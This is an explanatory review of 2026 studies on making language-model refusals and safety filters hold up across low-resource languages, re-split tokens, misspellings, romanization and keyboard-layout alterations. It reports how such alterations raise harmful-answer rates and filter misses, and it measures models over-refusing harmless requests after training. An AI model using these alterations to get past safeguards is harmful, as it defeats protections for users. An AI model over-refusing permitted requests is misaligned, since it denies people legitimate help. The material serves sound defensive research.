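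By their measure, the model refused 100% of the harmful requests before any training. But the judge rated 96.2% of these refusals as low-quality Hausa, and many responses did not engage with the request. The judge could label a response only as safe or unsafe, so nonsense counted as a refusal. Aziz and colleagues counted garbled text as a non-refusal, which helps explain why they found the same model refused only 28.8% of harmful requests in low-resource languages.

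Refusal of harmful requests stayed at 100% after every kind of training, so the versions differ only on the other measures. The last two columns are scored from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for partly helpful answers and medium-quality writing.

| Training | Harmless requests refused | Helpfulness on harmless requests | Language quality on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 40.5% | 0.180 | 0.238 |
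| SFT, 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| SFT and DPO, 3,000 examples | 11.0% | 0.255 | 0.023 |
| SFT and DPO, 10,000 examples | 11.0% | 0.235 | 0.036 |

SFT taught the model to write better refusals but also to refuse far more harmless requests. The training data covered six categories of harm and had no separate set of ordinary requests, which probably contributed to the over-refusal. The uncorrected translations still helped SFT, perhaps because they gave the model more varied Hausa to imitate.

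Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that DPO makes refusal more precise but reduces fluency. DPO may instead have mostly undone the fine-tuning, since the scores after DPO are almost the same as those of the untuned model.

### Transfer between languages

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested whether refusal training in one language protects users of another in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They started from versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B with the refusal direction removed, then used DPO to teach refusal again. The table gives the average percentage of harmful answers in six higher-resource European languages, then in six lower-resource ones.

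| Training data | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 / 59.0 | 67.2 / 68.7 |
| English only | 1.8 / 3.3 | 1.2 / 9.1 |
| The six higher-resource languages | 2.6 / 3.9 | 0.6 / 5.2 |
| All twelve languages | 1.1 / 6.0 | 0.2 / 0.8 |

The researchers conclude that training in English alone is not enough. The 70B results support this. In Slovenian, the rate of harmful answers was 19.8% after English-only training and 1.5% after training in all twelve languages, although the twelve-language set was twelve times as large. In the 8B model, English-only training led to fewer harmful answers overall than the full set, but it often made the model reply in the wrong language. Correct-language replies fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian.

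Refusal training usually transferred better between related languages. An 8B model trained only in Polish gave harmful answers to 5.6% of requests in Czech but 19.6% in Latvian. Training only in English worked unusually well, with a harmful answer rate of no more than 6.2% in any of the twelve languages. After training only in Latvian, the rate in English was 35.0%.

All twelve languages use Latin letters, so the experiment doesn't test transfer between scripts. The starting models could once refuse in several languages, and restoring that ability may be easier than teaching it. The training prompts were all harmful, and the main safety tests don't measure whether the models refuse harmless requests.

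### Training on altered tokens and spelling

The most direct evidence comes from Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*. They kept each request's characters the same but split them into different tokens. They then trained the model to give the same response to this version as a frozen copy of the model gave to the normal one. This method, called consistency training, needs no human-written refusals.

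They proved that re-splitting a request leaves the ideal response unchanged, because the request contains the same information. The proof would not cover removing diacritics, which can lose information. Without diacritics, Vietnamese *ban* could stand for several words, so a model trained to respond as if it always knew the original word would partly be learning to guess.

They tested OLMo-2-7B, an open model, by using a search program to find splits that weakened its refusal of 200 harmful requests. They measured over-refusal on 250 safe requests from XSTest, a benchmark of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

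| Training | Harmful answers to re-split requests | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% |
| SFT on re-split requests | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| Consistency training | 2.0% | 6.8% |

Consistency training restored refusal here with almost no increase in over-refusal, though every kind of training raised over-refusal in a smaller Llama model. Consistency training also lowered scores on general benchmarks somewhat.

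The results depended on both the mix and the variety of training requests. Training only on harmless requests left the rate of harmful answers at 31.5%, while training only on harmful ones made the model decline more than a third of harmless instructions. When Wolf and colleagues trained the smaller Llama model on fewer different requests, adding re-split copies of those requests did not make up for the ones removed.

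Consistency training also helped OLMo refuse misspelled harmful requests. Before the training, replacing eight characters at random in each harmful request raised its rate of harmful answers from 0% to 19.5%. Afterward the rate was at most 1.0%, although the model had not trained on misspellings. It also refused 6.4 percentage points more of the safe XSTest requests when they were misspelled. Wolf and colleagues did not test homoglyphs, missing diacritics or romanized text.

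Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, also trained models on random token splits. The models became much better at answering questions about re-split text, but the researchers did not measure refusal.

### Training safety filters on altered text

Other researchers have trained separate safety filters on altered text. This doesn't change whether the main model itself refuses.

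In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter filter on Russian and English. They applied eight alterations to both harmful and harmless examples, including transliteration and typing on the wrong keyboard layout. On a set of paired Russian requests, alterations raised the share of harmful requests the filter missed from 4.1% to 12.3%, and the share of harmless ones it flagged from 5.3% to 13.9%. Six rounds of extra data and one change of training objective repeatedly reduced one kind of error but increased the other. A larger filter might not face the same trade-off.

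Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) had better results with Bangla in *BanglaShield*. They trained a small classifier on each prompt in Bangla script, in Latin letters, and mixed with another language. Its macro-F1 was 87.8 on Bangla script and 84.4 on romanized text, while six general language models averaged 38.4 and 30.7.

The test was easier than ordinary use. The same program romanized the training and test prompts, so the spelling was probably more uniform than when people romanize text themselves. Of the 698 safe test prompts, 576 were customer complaints made from templates, which look nothing like harmful requests. The study can't show how often the classifier would block a harmless romanized question about a sensitive subject.

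### What training can reach that cleaning can't

Cleaning the text is better than training for changes that a fixed rule can undo, because cleaning can make both versions of a request identical, while training only makes the same response more likely. Cleaning is also easier to update, since a developer can add a missing look-alike to a table without retraining the model.

Górski and colleagues used both methods on their Polish classifier. Cleaning reduced the share of decisions changed by homoglyphs from 5.5% to 0%, and the share changed by inserted spaces from 10.0% to 2.4%. They deliberately did not restore missing diacritics and relied on training to handle them. The same approach makes sense for Yorùbá and Vietnamese, because a trained model can use the whole sentence without choosing one restored word.

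Training may not protect against alterations that differ from the training examples. An early version of the filter by Oblakov and colleagues missed 67.5% of harmful requests typed on the wrong keyboard layout, because its training data had represented six letters differently from the test. After they corrected the mismatch and rebalanced the data, it missed 12.5%. It still missed 30.7% of requests in an informal style absent from its training. The spelling results from Wolf and colleagues suggest better transfer, but they involve a different kind of model and alteration.

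Neither method helps much when the model can't recover the meaning. Suppose it can read a share k of requests in some form and always responds correctly to those. It can't tell harmful from harmless among the rest, so it refuses the same share r of both. Then

harmful requests refused = k + (1 − k)r
harmless requests refused = (1 − k)r.

The harm gap is k, whatever the value of r. If the model reads 40% of Arabizi requests, it can refuse 90% of the harmful ones only by also refusing 50% of the harmless ones. Llama 3's refusal rates after fine-tuning were similar, at 88.6% for harmful requests and 57.1% for harmless ones, although Zbib and colleagues did not test how well it read Arabizi.

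Refusal training is more likely to help when the model can recover the meaning of a request but doesn't use it, as Bin Safi found for several Qwen models. If the model can't recover the meaning, it first needs to learn from more ordinary romanized text. That text should be accompanied by harmful requests and refusals in the same script. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, cites Upadhayay and Behzadan's finding that training a model on a new language can weaken its safety even when all the new data is harmless.
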